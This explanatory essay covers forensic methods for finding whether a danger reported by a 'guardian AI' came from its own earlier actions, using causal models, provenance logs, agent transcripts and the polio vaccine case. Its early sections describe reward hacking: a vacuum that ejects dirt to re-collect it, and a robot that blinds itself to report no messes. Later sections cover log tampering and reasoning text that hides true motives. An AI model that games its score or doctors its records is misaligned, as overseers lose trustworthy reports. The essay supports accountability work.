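# Tracing a Reported Danger Back to a Guardian AI's Own Earlier Actions

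## How could a guardian AI be the source of a danger it reports?

A guardian AI is an AI system that is assigned to detect and prevent serious dangers and has the power to act on what it detects. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would serve as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and stop its inhabitants from harming one another. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more modest "AI nanny", somewhat above human intelligence, with links to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would limit dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent successor within 200 years. The term also fits much narrower systems, such as one that protects a single power grid.

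A guardian's reports matter because they justify what it does next. When it reports an attack, its operators may let it block accounts, seize equipment or take over controls that they would otherwise leave to humans. Some of the dangers it reports may result from its own earlier actions. Goertzel gives his nanny a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, so a group that built tools to resist the nanny would count as a danger, and the nanny's own conduct might have led the group to build them. An attack that would have happened anyway is a reason to give the guardian more freedom to act, while an attack set off by its last seizure of equipment is a reason for fewer seizures, but the two may look exactly the same.

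To find out which it was, someone has to trace that particular danger back to its origin. This is a different job from measuring, over many cases, whether a guardian raises or lowers the general level of danger: a guardian could do a great deal of good on average and still have brought on the attack it reported this morning. Nobody has run such a trace on a system of the kind that Yudkowsky or Goertzel described, since none exists. The methods come from the theory of causation, law, computer forensics and epidemiology, and from investigations of recent AI incidents. ("Causal tracing" also names an unrelated method for locating facts inside neural networks.)

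A vacuum cleaner is the simplest example of an agent that makes its own work. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider scoring a floor-cleaning agent by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. They warn that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. The owner wants a clean floor, but the weight of the dirt is easier to measure. In a later edition's version, the machine ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) lists that version as an example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

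A guardian whose operators score it on the number of threats it stops has the same incentive. Scoring it on the absence of threats creates a different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and might disable its own vision so that it doesn't find any. A guardian that did the same would report too few threats, and its lack of reports would be as misleading as the first guardian's alarms.

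The vacuum cleaner is an easy case, though. Its score explains why it brings in dirt, and it acts alone, so a camera in the room would show where the dirt came from. A guardian AI can cause a danger without such an incentive, through a mistake or a side effect, and the danger may come about through the decisions of people it never dealt with directly. Showing that its designers chose a sensible score, or that it did not aim to cause trouble, therefore does not rule it out as the source.

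### Six relations between an earlier action and a reported danger

A guardian AI's earlier action can be related to a danger it later reports in any of six ways. The small examples here are invented.

- The guardian sees its own activity and takes it for an attack. One part of the system tests a network for weak passwords; another part detects the testing and raises the alarm. There is no danger.
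- The guardian creates the danger directly. It shuts off a cooling pump to contain a suspected intrusion, and the plant overheats. The vacuum cleaner with its load of dirt belongs here.
- The guardian supplies the means, or opens a weakness. It installs a master key on every machine so that it can inspect them all, and a thief who had wanted to get in for years copies the key.
- The guardian provokes another agent, that is, it gives someone a reason to create the danger. The thief wanted to get in before the key existed; a person whom the guardian provokes may have had no such wish until the guardian acted.
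- The guardian merely looks harder and finds what was already there. It doubles its sensors and discovers intruders who have been in the network for a year.
- There is no connection. The action came first and the danger came later.

Whether a guardian AI caused a danger it reports depends on whether the danger itself, and not just the alarm, resulted from its actions. If a guardian doubles its sensors and finds intruders who were already there, its action led to the report but not to the intrusion. A critic who noticed only that alarms rose after the new sensors went in might conclude that the guardian was causing trouble, when it was doing its job. If the guardian detects its own password test, its action again led to the report, but this time there was no intruder.

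A reported danger may have no connection to anything the guardian did, and someone who already suspects the guardian tends to give this possibility too little weight. A busy guardian may act thousands of times a day, so almost any danger it reports will follow shortly after one of its actions. The guardian can be to blame only if its action came first, but that order is very weak evidence of blame.

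A guardian can contribute to the same attack in more than one way. One of its actions may give the attackers a motive, and another may give them the opportunity. A danger the guardian helped cause is still real, unless the guardian has mistaken its own activity for an attack. If it provoked a group into attacking a hospital, the hospital still needs defending, but the operators also have to decide whether to let the guardian keep doing what provoked the group.

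### The voter-file alarm of August 2018

A false alarm at the US Democratic Party comes close to that kind of mistake, although people made it, not a guardian AI. In the early hours of 21 August 2018, two companies alerted Bob Lord, the chief security officer of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national governing body. Lookout, a security firm that searches the internet for threats, and DigitalOcean, a hosting firm, had seen a live website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the party's voter database. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) reports that Lord and the contractor that runs VoteBuilder agreed the site was a nearly complete phishing attempt, a trick to make party officials type their passwords into a fake page. DigitalOcean suspended the account behind the site, and the DNC contacted the authorities.

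By Thursday the attack had turned out to be a test. Further investigation identified the account holder as a web contractor hired by the Michigan Democrats. The accounts agree that the site came from the party's own side, which is what matters for the trace, but they differ on who the testers were. Barrow says they were a technology company that the state party had engaged, while MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018) calls them "friendly volunteers". Gizmodo's *DNC now says hacking attempt was just a phishing test* names DigiDems as the creator of the fake site and reports that the group acknowledged its tests of the Michigan campaign's security had "tripped an external alarm".

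The original alarm was correct except about who had built the site and why. The site existed, copied the real login page, and was almost ready to collect passwords. Studying the page further would not have corrected the error, because a good phishing test looks like phishing. Identifying the account holder would have. Lord complained about the same kind of missing information. He told Barrow that whoever runs such a test has to notify others who might see it and mistake it for an attack.

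VICE's *Democrats scared the shit out of themselves* reports that, before anyone knew the alarm's origin, the DNC locked every voter-file account that had been dormant for more than 90 days and did not tell the state parties. Some volunteers could not log in to knock on doors or make calls. Lord told the state parties on the Wednesday that the attempt was "further proof" of constant threats. SecurityWeek reported that, after the attempt turned out to be a drill, he called the incident "further proof" of the need for vigilance. Both statements have some merit, but an event that would support the same conclusion whether it was an attack or a drill is weak evidence for that conclusion.

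The DNC's first response was still reasonable. SecurityWeek quotes Mike Murray, who led Lookout's intelligence team, as saying that nobody knows an alarm is false until someone has investigated it. Suspending a suspicious account on the Tuesday took little effort and was easy to undo. A false alarm becomes a problem when the response takes a lot of effort or can't be undone, or when the alarm is recorded as another attack and nobody corrects the record.

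The episode is an imperfect model for a guardian AI because the act that the DNC mistook for an attack was a state party's rather than its own, and the state party had not told the DNC about it. The closest parallel is a guardian with many parts or copies, where one copy runs a test and another, with no record of the test, reports an intruder. A single system with a complete memory of its own actions should make this mistake less often, if it checks that memory before raising the alarm.

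### Structural causal models and the grid example

The causal chain in the voter-file case was short and ended with one contractor. When a chain is longer and involves several actions and several groups of people, phrases like "led to" become too vague to dispute. A structural causal model makes the claims explicit. It consists of variables, each representing something that could have turned out differently, and equations for how each variable depends on the others. People use it to work out counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

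*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) illustrates the idea with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. Let F be 1 if there is a fire, L be 1 if lightning strikes and ML be 1 if someone lights the match. Given dry wood and enough oxygen, the equation is F = L or ML. As in a computer program, the right-hand side sets the value of the left. Background conditions such as the dryness of the wood are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model and the modeller takes them as given. The variables whose values the equations determine are endogenous.

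Each equation describes a separate mechanism, so overriding one leaves the others unchanged. Setting L to 0 by hand shows what would have happened without the lightning. This replaces the rule that normally determines L, and the equation for the fire becomes F = ML, so ML alone determines whether there is still a fire. Setting F to 0, as if rain had put the fire out, does not change L. The model therefore distinguishes causes from effects, which an ordinary algebraic equation would not do.

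In this literature, "intervention" means setting a variable by hand. It is also the natural word for a guardian's actions in the world, such as seizing a server or closing a valve to prevent a danger.

Suppose a guardian AI protects a power grid. It suspects a group of hackers and seizes their servers. Separately, it routes control of all the substations through one gateway. The hackers attack the grid only because of the seizure, and the single gateway lets their attack threaten every substation, so the guardian reports a grid-wide danger. A second group may have been waiting, and would have attacked if the first had not.

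| Variable | Meaning when the value is 1 | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The guardian seizes the first group's servers | none; taken as given | 1 |
| G | The guardian routes control of all substations through one gateway | none; taken as given | 1 |
| A | The first group attacks | A = S | 1 |
| R | The second group is ready | none; taken as given | not visible in the events |
| B | The second group attacks | B = R and not A | 0 |
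| D | There is a grid-wide danger | D = (A or B) and G | 1 |

The guardian's seizure, S, gives the first group a motive to attack but doesn't change how vulnerable the grid is. G gives nobody a reason to attack, but it turns what might have been trouble at one substation into a danger to the whole grid. The equation for D requires both an attacker and the gateway, so in terms of the six relations, the guardian has both provoked the danger and opened the weakness that made it possible.

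R, whether the second group was ready, is hard to learn. The second group stayed quiet because the first attacked, and it would have stayed quiet whether or not it was ready, so B = 0 gives no information about R. What would have happened without the seizure depends on R, so an investigator has to establish R from other evidence.

The value 0 also needs a definition. G = 0 could mean that the substations kept their earlier, separate controls, or that someone switched the gateway off during operation, which might itself be a disaster. The example uses the first meaning, and likewise S = 0 means that the guardian left the servers alone. Amodei and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they considered judging a robot's impact against a baseline in which it does nothing, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is far from passive.

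Setting S to 0 by hand also removes the seizure without changing what came before it. This matters in a different case, where the first group was hostile from the start and its hostility led to both the seizure and the attack. An accuser might argue that without the seizure there would have been no attack, since the guardian would have held back only from a peaceful group. That argument wrongly changes the group's earlier hostility, which the model leaves as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that David Lewis's theory also excludes such "backtracking" counterfactuals when judging causes, and normally holds the past fixed up to the moment of the supposed change.

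A guardian is harder to model than a forest fire because its reports lead to actions, which may lead to further reports. Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback, in which no variable can influence itself through others. They add that one can usually fit a story to this form by time-stamping its events. A seizure on Monday and a seizure on Thursday then become separate variables, so Thursday's seizure can depend on Wednesday's attack without circularity, but the model grows each time the loop repeats.

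Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict about causes depends on the model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts on whether one event caused another. They regard this as an advantage because it lets people argue about which model better represents the world. In the grid example, the argument would be about the equation A = S. An operator who wanted to defend the guardian could say that the first group had already decided to attack, and replace the equation with A = 1, whatever the value of S, since both models fit everything that happened.

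The forest fire equation, F = L or ML, rests on well-tested knowledge of how lightning and matches set fire to dry wood. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a particular group of hackers responds when it loses its servers, so A = S is a much bolder claim, even though it looks simpler. Messages showing that the group planned the attack before the seizure would count heavily against A = S, while messages showing that it first discussed the grid an hour after losing its servers would count for it, provided that the investigator can trust the clock on both sets of records.

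## What do action logs and provenance records prove?

Investigators may never obtain the hackers' messages, but they should have the guardian's action log, a time-ordered record of what the system did and the inputs and instructions it received. A good log can establish when the guardian seized the servers and who approved the seizure. It also narrows the set of later events that the seizure could have influenced. It can't show what would have happened without the seizure, because it records only actual events.

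### What a useful log holds

Ordinary software logs mostly list events such as logins and file changes. An AI agent needs a fuller log because a language model chooses each step based on the text currently in its context, and the same instruction can lead to different actions on different days. The table applies the main items in such a log to the grid example.

| Item in the log | What an investigator can establish | What stays open |
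|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as sensor readings, files and instructions | What information the guardian had before it seized the servers | Whether that information affected its decision |
| Reasoning text that the model wrote before acting | Which reasons and alternatives it mentioned | Whether those reasons determined its choice |
| Tool calls | What the guardian tried to do | Whether the attempt worked |
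| Tool results | Whether the command succeeded | How the owners of the servers reacted |
| Messages to other agents | What the guardian asked or told them, and when | What they would have done anyway |
| Model version and settings | Which system made the decision, and whether an update came shortly before it | Why that version chose as it did |
| Times | Which actions came too late to have caused the danger | Whether an earlier action did cause it |
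| Authorisation | Who approved the seizure | Whether that person foresaw the consequences |

A log needs separate entries for a tool call and its result. If the guardian ordered the change to a single gateway but got an error, the substations kept their separate controls, so G was 0 despite the attempt. Authorisation records can also help identify a false alarm, as a shared record of the phishing test could have done in the voter-file case.

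A guardian that runs for months also needs a record of how its memory changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that save notes, skills or rules from their own experience and reuse them later, so that "past events become future causes". Suppose that in March the guardian notes that one hosting company is slow to remove intruders, and in June it turns the note into a rule to seize any suspicious server there. In August it seizes the hackers' servers under that rule. The August entries show only that the guardian followed its rule, so an investigator needs the March and June entries to learn where the rule came from. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking a piece of stored information each time its role changes, because a remark that was harmless as a note may be dangerous as a rule.

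### Provenance graphs

A log puts events in order, and a provenance record adds the connections between them. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. An entity is something like a file or a report. An activity is a process that uses or generates entities. An agent is a person or a piece of software responsible for an activity.

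In the grid example, an intelligence report about the hackers is an entity. The guardian's threat assessment is an activity that used the report and generated another entity, the seizure order. The seizure is an activity that used the order. The guardian is the agent responsible for both activities, and the operator who approved the seizure is also an agent. An investigator can draw the record as a graph, with arrows for "used" and "was generated by", and follow the arrows from the seizure back to the report.

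The W3C model predates today's AI agents and has no specific categories for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to include them. The extended model treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run and language model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, recorded with its name, provider and settings, and generates a response. If the agent ran a tool based on a response, the graph connects the tool run to the call that generated the response.

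The team applied this to a metal 3D printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next one, an analysis program scores them, and an AI agent picks a setting. The agent also considers its earlier decisions, so one bad choice can affect every layer above it. A user can use the provenance graph to trace a surprising decision at layer 2 back to the prompt, response, scores and sensor readings behind it, or forward to the later decisions that used it.

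A guardian AI has the same kind of loop, but the printer is a much easier case because everything passed between its layers goes through the same computer system. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the printing process, and they had not yet finished the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation. The test showed that the graph can answer such questions, but it did not measure how often the answers lead to the true source of an error.

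### Tracing backwards from an alert

*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) introduced the method of working back from an alert through a computer's records. Its tool, BackTracker, was designed to find out how an intruder got into a machine. BackTracker logs operating system events through which one thing can affect another, such as a program starting another program or reading or writing a file. Each event has a source, a target and a time.

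In the example of the guardian that installs a master key on every machine, an administrator finds at 10:00 that somebody has altered a settings file on one of them. The tool reads the log from the last entry to the first. It keeps an event only if it could have affected something already in the graph, and early enough to matter.

| Time | Event | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | A backup program reads the settings file | No. Reading the file did not change it |
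| 9:45 | The remote-login program receives data from the network | No. The program had already altered the file by then |
| 9:40 | The remote-login program writes to the settings file | Yes. From now on, only what affected this program before 9:40 matters |
| 9:30 | The remote-login program reads the master key | Yes. From now on, only what affected the key before 9:30 matters |
| 9:20 | A clock program writes to its own log | No. It affected nothing in the graph |
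| 9:10 | The guardian writes the master key | Yes. The trace has reached the guardian |

In the 2005 journal version of their paper, King and Chen report testing the tool on three real attacks against a deliberately vulnerable computer and a fourth attack that they staged. The 24-hour log for one of the real attacks contained 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from an altered login program narrowed these to 9,825, and filtering out routine activity left 28. King and Chen acknowledge that filtering out a file that many programs use may also hide a link in the attack.

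Those 28 events led back to both the attacker and one of the researchers. The attacker had broken in through the web server and downloaded a package of malicious software. The researcher later logged in, noticed the suspicious file and ran it out of curiosity. The file then replaced several system programs, including the login program where the trace began. The graph connects the damage to both people but doesn't show how to divide the responsibility between them. A guardian that opened a suspicious file to inspect it could end up in the researcher's position.

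A trace also can't follow links that were never recorded. If an intruder steals a password, leaves, and logs in with it a week later, BackTracker can trace the damage to that login but not to the theft, because the link between them is the intruder's memory. Provocation leaves a similar gap. If the seizure angered the hackers, the guardian's log doesn't record their anger, so a trace back from the attack would stop at their first hostile connection.

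### Dependence explosion

Tracing backward through the records often finds too many links. Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, address this problem, known as dependence explosion. A long-running program, such as a web server, takes in many inputs and produces many outputs. An operating-system log shows these inputs and outputs, but not which input the program was working on when it produced a particular output. To be safe, an investigator has to assume that each output may depend on every earlier input. If a server has handled 10,000 requests when it writes a malicious file, the provenance graph links the file to all 10,000.

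A guardian AI that runs as a single long process would have the same problem. After a month, its log would link the seizure of the servers to every alert, message and sensor reading the AI had received since it started. Someone who wanted to blame the seizure on a particular operator's instruction could trace a path from that instruction to the seizure, but they could trace an equally good path from a weather forecast the AI had received.

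As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose dividing a long-running program's work into smaller units and logging each one separately. For a web server, a unit could be one request. They report a significant gain in accuracy with little loss of speed. An AI agent's work also divides naturally into units, such as single tasks or model calls, but its memory links them. If the guardian summarises a month of alerts in a note and reads the note before each task, every task again depends on the whole month. The log would have to show which notes the guardian loaded for which task, and even then the investigator would know only that the guardian had read them.

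The number of links also depends on where the search begins. King and Chen warn that tracing forwards from an intruder's action quickly implicates almost everything. If the intruder changes the password file, every user who later logs in relies on that file, so every file those users change looks contaminated. A critic who traces forwards from one of the guardian's actions will have the same problem, so it's better to start from the reported danger and trace back. If there are several reported dangers, an investigator can trace each one back and look at where the graphs overlap, because the early steps of an attack tend to contribute to all its later effects.

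An attacker can also add misleading links on purpose. King and Chen point out that an intruder can implicate an innocent program by reading a file that the program wrote. Hackers who wanted the guardian to look responsible could open its published security notices just before attacking.

### Possible influence and actual causes

Backward tracing relies on the order of events, but clocks on different machines often disagree. In a 1978 paper, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined what it means for one event to have "happened before" another without using clocks. Within a single process, each step happened before the steps that follow it, and a message was sent before it was received. These links can be chained. If the guardian seized a server before sending a message, and another agent closed a port after receiving that message, then the seizure happened before the port closed.

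If no such chain connects two events, neither can have influenced the other through the channels in the log. This can clear the guardian of blame, but only if the log covers every channel. For example, the hackers might have learned of the seizure from a news report, which the log may not include. A chain connecting two events shows only that influence was possible.

Records of information flow are more specific than records of order because they show that something passed from one place to another, but they don't show that it made a difference. King and Chen distinguish between affecting an object and controlling it. A program that writes a file largely controls its contents, but a program that adds a filename to a shared folder barely affects the programs that later list the folder. BackTracker therefore concentrates on events that give an attacker a lot of control. A seizure may have a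 large effect on hackers while giving the guardian almost no control over what they do next, so a rule that suits software could discard the event that provoked them.

*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) compares provenance graphs with Halpern and Pearl's structural causal models. It examines the Open Provenance Model, a draft standard with rules for inferring new links from those already in a graph. If a process used an input and generated an output, the output "was derived from" the input, and a chain of such steps links the last output to the first input. The standard describes its links as running from cause to effect, but they do not always match Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which roughly requires that the event made a difference under some suitable circumstances.

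A small addition to the grid example shows that the rules can derive an action from an input that did not cause it. Suppose the guardian seizes the servers if its detector reports a threat (T = 1) or an operator orders the seizure (O = 1), so that S = T or O. The detector reports nothing, the operator gives the order, and the guardian seizes the servers. The program read both inputs, so the rules derive the seizure from both, but the lack of a threat report did not cause it. Changing T from 0 to 1 would only have given the guardian another reason to act, and when T = 1 it seizes the servers whatever the value of O.

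Cheney concludes that the rules are "complete, but unsound", meaning that following the links finds every actual cause but may also pick up inputs that made no difference. He adds that identifying actual causes is NP-hard even when every variable is a simple yes or no, so no known method stays fast as models grow. Following links is fast, so simple rules for following them cannot give the right answer in general. Cheney says that these observations "are not deep" and that a different theory of causation might lead to different conclusions. However, the problem in the example can still arise whenever a program reads something that has no bearing on the result, and AI agents read a great deal.

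The claim that the rules find every actual cause also assumes that the graph contains every route by which one thing influenced another. A guardian's own graph leaves out the hackers' deliberations, so its records can omit the guardian's connection to people it provoked. The records can also link the guardian to dangers it had no effect on.

Cheney's paper also explains why a list of values is not enough to answer a counterfactual question. Take a program that adds 1 to X to get Y, then doubles Y to get Z. If X was 3, an accurate log would list 3, 4 and 8. Someone who asks what Z would have been if Y had been 5 also needs to know that Z is always twice Y. When a language model makes the guardian's decisions, the corresponding rule is the model itself and everything it had read. The obvious way to find out whether the guardian would have seized the servers without the operator's order is to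 run the model again with the order removed.

### The OpenClaw study

Rerunning an AI agent is difficult. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They studied OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer, passes instructions to a language model and acts through tools such as a web browser and a command line. They installed it on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and saved a copy of the disk after each one. By comparing consecutive copies and reading the program's source code, they worked out which traces each kind of action leaves.

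Much of the agent's history was still on the disk. Its session transcripts contained the user's messages, the tool calls with their exact arguments, the results and the times. Deleting a session renamed its transcript but left the contents intact. Old copies of the settings file showed roughly how the configuration had changed. Separate files listed the tasks that the agent had run on a schedule, without a new request from the user.

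The most serious gap was the agent's context, meaning all the input the language model received when it made a decision. OpenClaw assembles this from instructions, memory files and recent conversation, and does not keep a lasting copy. An investigator can partly rebuild it from the transcript, which includes the agent's own edits to its memory files but not edits a user made directly. Reasoning text was also incomplete, because OpenClaw saves what the model provider returns, and for several leading models that is only a summary. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research which found that models often fail to mention the cues that shaped their answers, so even the full reasoning text might omit the real reason.

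To link an action to its origin, they propose going backwards through the transcript from the tool call to the reasoning before it, and from there to whatever the reasoning cites. That might be a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. The investigator then places the action in one of four classes:

- the user directly instructed it;
- the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction;
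- the agent initiated it on its own;
- the evidence does not settle the matter.

OpenClaw can create temporary helpers, called subagents, and give them tasks. In a subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction is labeled "user", as a human's message would be. An investigator who read only that transcript could easily conclude that a person had ordered the action. An investigator who also has the main agent's transcript can correct the mistake, because it contains the call that created the subagent. If a guardian had many copies, investigators would need to make the same check before blaming an operator for what one copy had told another to do.

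Gruber and Hilgert describe this kind of attribution as interpretation, and they don't report how often it identifies the right origin. Their method still suits a guardian well at the start of a trace, where it could show whether the seizure came from an operator's order, a rule in memory or the guardian's own initiative. It stops at the guardian's last recorded action, so it cannot show why the hackers attacked. Neither this study nor the work on BackTracker and PROV-AGENT involved a guardian AI.

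The study also found that OpenClaw could behave differently from one run to the next, even when the researchers fixed every condition they could. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file that it checks periodically. A language model's output is partly random, the context differs slightly each time, and outside services return different answers. If an investigator reruns the guardian once without the operator's order and it leaves the servers alone, that is weak evidence that the order mattered, because the guardian might also have left them alone on a second run with the order. Many reruns with and without the order would give a better idea of how much it mattered, if the investigator could reconstruct the context.

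### Tamper-evident logs and legal duties

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the records. In a hash-chained log, the system calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and includes it in the next one. Changing even one character of an entry changes its fingerprint, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Someone who alters the record of the seizure would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. The operators can make even this detectable by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party, so that an auditor can later check the chain against it.

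Hash chaining protects entries only after the system has written them. If the guardian records a false reason for the seizure, or records nothing, the chain preserves the falsehood or the gap. It therefore matters which system writes the log. King and Chen ran the computer under study inside a virtual machine and collected the log from outside it, where an intruder in the virtual machine could not edit the file. Even so, an intruder who took over the core of the operating system inside the virtual machine could have acted without leaving accurate entries. A guardian's operators could also collect records from outside it, by having the network equipment or servers it controls log its commands.

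Investigators can also find missing entries by comparing independent records. Gruber and Hilgert note that if a tool call appears in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in the session transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives later than that can't make the comparison.

European law will set minimum standards for keeping such records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

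These duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in the electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers. A guardian that protects a power grid's physical operation would probably fall under the earlier date. One that only looks for hackers might be exempt, because the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

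Six months may also be too short for a trace. If a guardian discovers intruders who broke into the network a year ago, an operator that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the entries from that time. Nobody could then check whether the guardian's own actions had made the break-in possible.

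## How can origin be shown after the trail leaves the guardian's records?

Suppose the guardian AI installs its master key on every machine, and a thief copies one of the keys and sells it. Months later, a stranger uses it to break into a substation. The guardian's log covers the installation and the substation's log covers the break-in, but nobody recorded the sale. If the guardian had put a different serial number in each copy, an investigator could still use the number on the stranger's key to identify the machine it came from.

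A marker is a feature, like this serial number, that travels with whatever the guardian released and turns up again in the danger. An investigator can use it to link the two even when nobody recorded some of the steps in between, whereas a provenance graph needs a record of every step. To be useful, a marker has to be unlikely to arise by chance and has to survive copying, sometimes by people who would like to remove it. People outside the guardian also have to be able to read it, because otherwise only the guardian's operators could check whether a danger was their own.

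The best-documented example comes from public health, where a programme for eradicating polio has traced outbreaks to its own vaccine.

### Vaccine-derived poliovirus

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2018), in *Type 2 Poliovirus Detection after Global Withdrawal of Trivalent Oral Vaccine*, explain that the weakened virus multiplies in the intestine and produces immunity there, which limits further spread. As it multiplies, it can mutate and regain the ability to paralyse people and spread from person to person. They put the risk at one or two cases of paralysis per million people vaccinated, and about one outbreak per 500 million.

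The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the international partnership that runs the programme, is in a similar position to a guardian AI. It searches for polio and responds with vaccine, and some of the polio it finds descends from vaccine it gave earlier.

Vaccination records alone could not show this. Macklin, O'Reilly and colleagues (2020) note in *Evolving epidemiology of poliovirus serotype 2* that type 2 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 2,000 people it infects. Most of the people who pass the virus along between the original dose and a paralysed child are therefore never diagnosed with polio. Of the paralysed children in their study, all of whom had vaccine-derived virus, 27% had reportedly never received a polio vaccine, so the virus had reached them from someone else's dose.

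The marker is in the virus's genes. Laboratories compare one 903-letter gene, which codes for a protein in the virus's shell, with the same gene in the vaccine strain. They class a type 2 virus as vaccine-like if fewer than six letters differ, and as vaccine-derived if six or more do. A vaccine-derived virus descends from the vaccine but has been multiplying long enough to change. A wild virus has a separate ancestry and differs from the vaccine strain in far more places.

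Outsiders can read this marker too. *Supplementary Surveillance of Poliovirus Circulation in the Russian Federation* describes tests on young children who arrived in Russia from Tajikistan in 2021, when Tajikistan was fighting an outbreak with a new type 2 vaccine. The tests found type 2 virus in 109 of the children. In 106 of them the virus descended from the new vaccine, and in two it was related to the outbreak. Russia had not registered the vaccine, but its laboratories could still distinguish virus that came from Tajikistan's protective measure from the outbreak virus.

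### Dating the original dose

Mutations accumulate at a fairly steady average rate, so their number gives a rough date for the original dose. Macklin and colleagues use a rate from earlier research, 0.0114 changes per letter per year. For a gene of about 900 letters, that is roughly ten changes a year, or one every 35 days. They assume the first change happens immediately, so a virus with n changes has been evolving for about (n − 1) × 35 days.

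In a hypothetical case, a laboratory finds a virus with 11 changes on 1 November 2017. Ten waits of 35 days put the original dose about 350 days earlier, in November 2016. But mutations happen at random, so the model treats each wait as random, with an average of 35 days, and calculates how much the total could vary. The 95% interval runs from about 610 to about 170 days before detection, or from March 2016 to May 2017.

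Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the dose came before or after 1 May 2016. The interval includes both possibilities, but the probability that it came after is about 94%. Macklin and colleagues counted a virus as coming from a later dose if that probability was at least 90%, so this one would qualify. For outbreaks with several viruses, they combined the estimates from the first three.

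They had the number of changes in each virus but not the full sequences, which would have let them draw a family tree and date the doses more accurately. Their 95% intervals were between 304 and 1,100 days wide, which is narrow enough to separate many old doses from new ones but rarely enough to identify a particular week of vaccination.

### Outbreaks after the 2016 withdrawal

The date 1 May 2016 matters because GPEI had just withdrawn the type 2 vaccine from routine use. The last naturally occurring case of wild type 2 polio was in 1999, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes over 90% of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks to the type 2 component. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within two weeks to an oral vaccine containing only types 1 and 3.

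Planners expected a few more type 2 outbreaks from old doses, followed by a decline. Countries also began giving children an injected vaccine with no live virus, which can prevent paralysis but does little to stop the virus from spreading. To stop an outbreak, health workers had to use a live oral vaccine against type 2 alone, and that vaccine could start new outbreaks. An outbreak after the switch could therefore descend from a routine dose given before the switch or an emergency dose given after it.

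Macklin and colleagues used the mutation dates to tell which. They identified 41 separate outbreaks between May 2016 and November 2019.

| When the outbreak emerged | Outbreaks | Estimated date of the original dose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 to April 2017 | 6 | Five before the switch, one close to it |
| May 2017 to April 2018 | 5 | One before, four after |
| May 2018 to November 2019 | 30 | One before, 29 after |

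Only the early outbreaks fitted the planners' expectations. Of the 837 individual viruses that laboratories had sequenced, 548 (65.5%) had at least a 90% probability of coming from a dose given after the switch.

The next step was to look for a campaign that could have supplied the dose. For 392 of the 548 viruses (71.5%), the same country had held an emergency campaign with the type 2 vaccine during the estimated interval. For another 135 (24.6%), a neighbouring country had held one. Health workers had carried out 126 of these campaigns, with more than 300 million doses. The timing and location of the campaigns were consistent with their having started 27 of the 41 outbreaks. Thirteen of those 27 outbreaks were in Angola and the Central African Republic, and the matching campaigns were across the border in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

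The match to a campaign is weaker evidence than the sequence. Nigeria held 37 rounds of emergency vaccination in three and a half years, so an interval of a year or more would include at least one round almost regardless of where the virus came from. When several campaigns fitted, the researchers picked the nearest in place and then in time, a sensible rule that could still select the wrong one. The virus could also have come from outside these campaigns. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, report that leftover vials of the old vaccine may have started at least one outbreak. In Pakistan, two outbreaks appeared although nobody had used the type 2 vaccine in outbreak response there for more than a year before the estimated date of the original dose. Investigators were considering imported virus and accidental use of the vaccine.

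A guardian AI's operators could have the same difficulty with a marked key. Its serial number might show that the key was theirs and came from a batch issued in June, but not which of 50 machines the thief copied it from.

### Would fewer doses have meant less polio?

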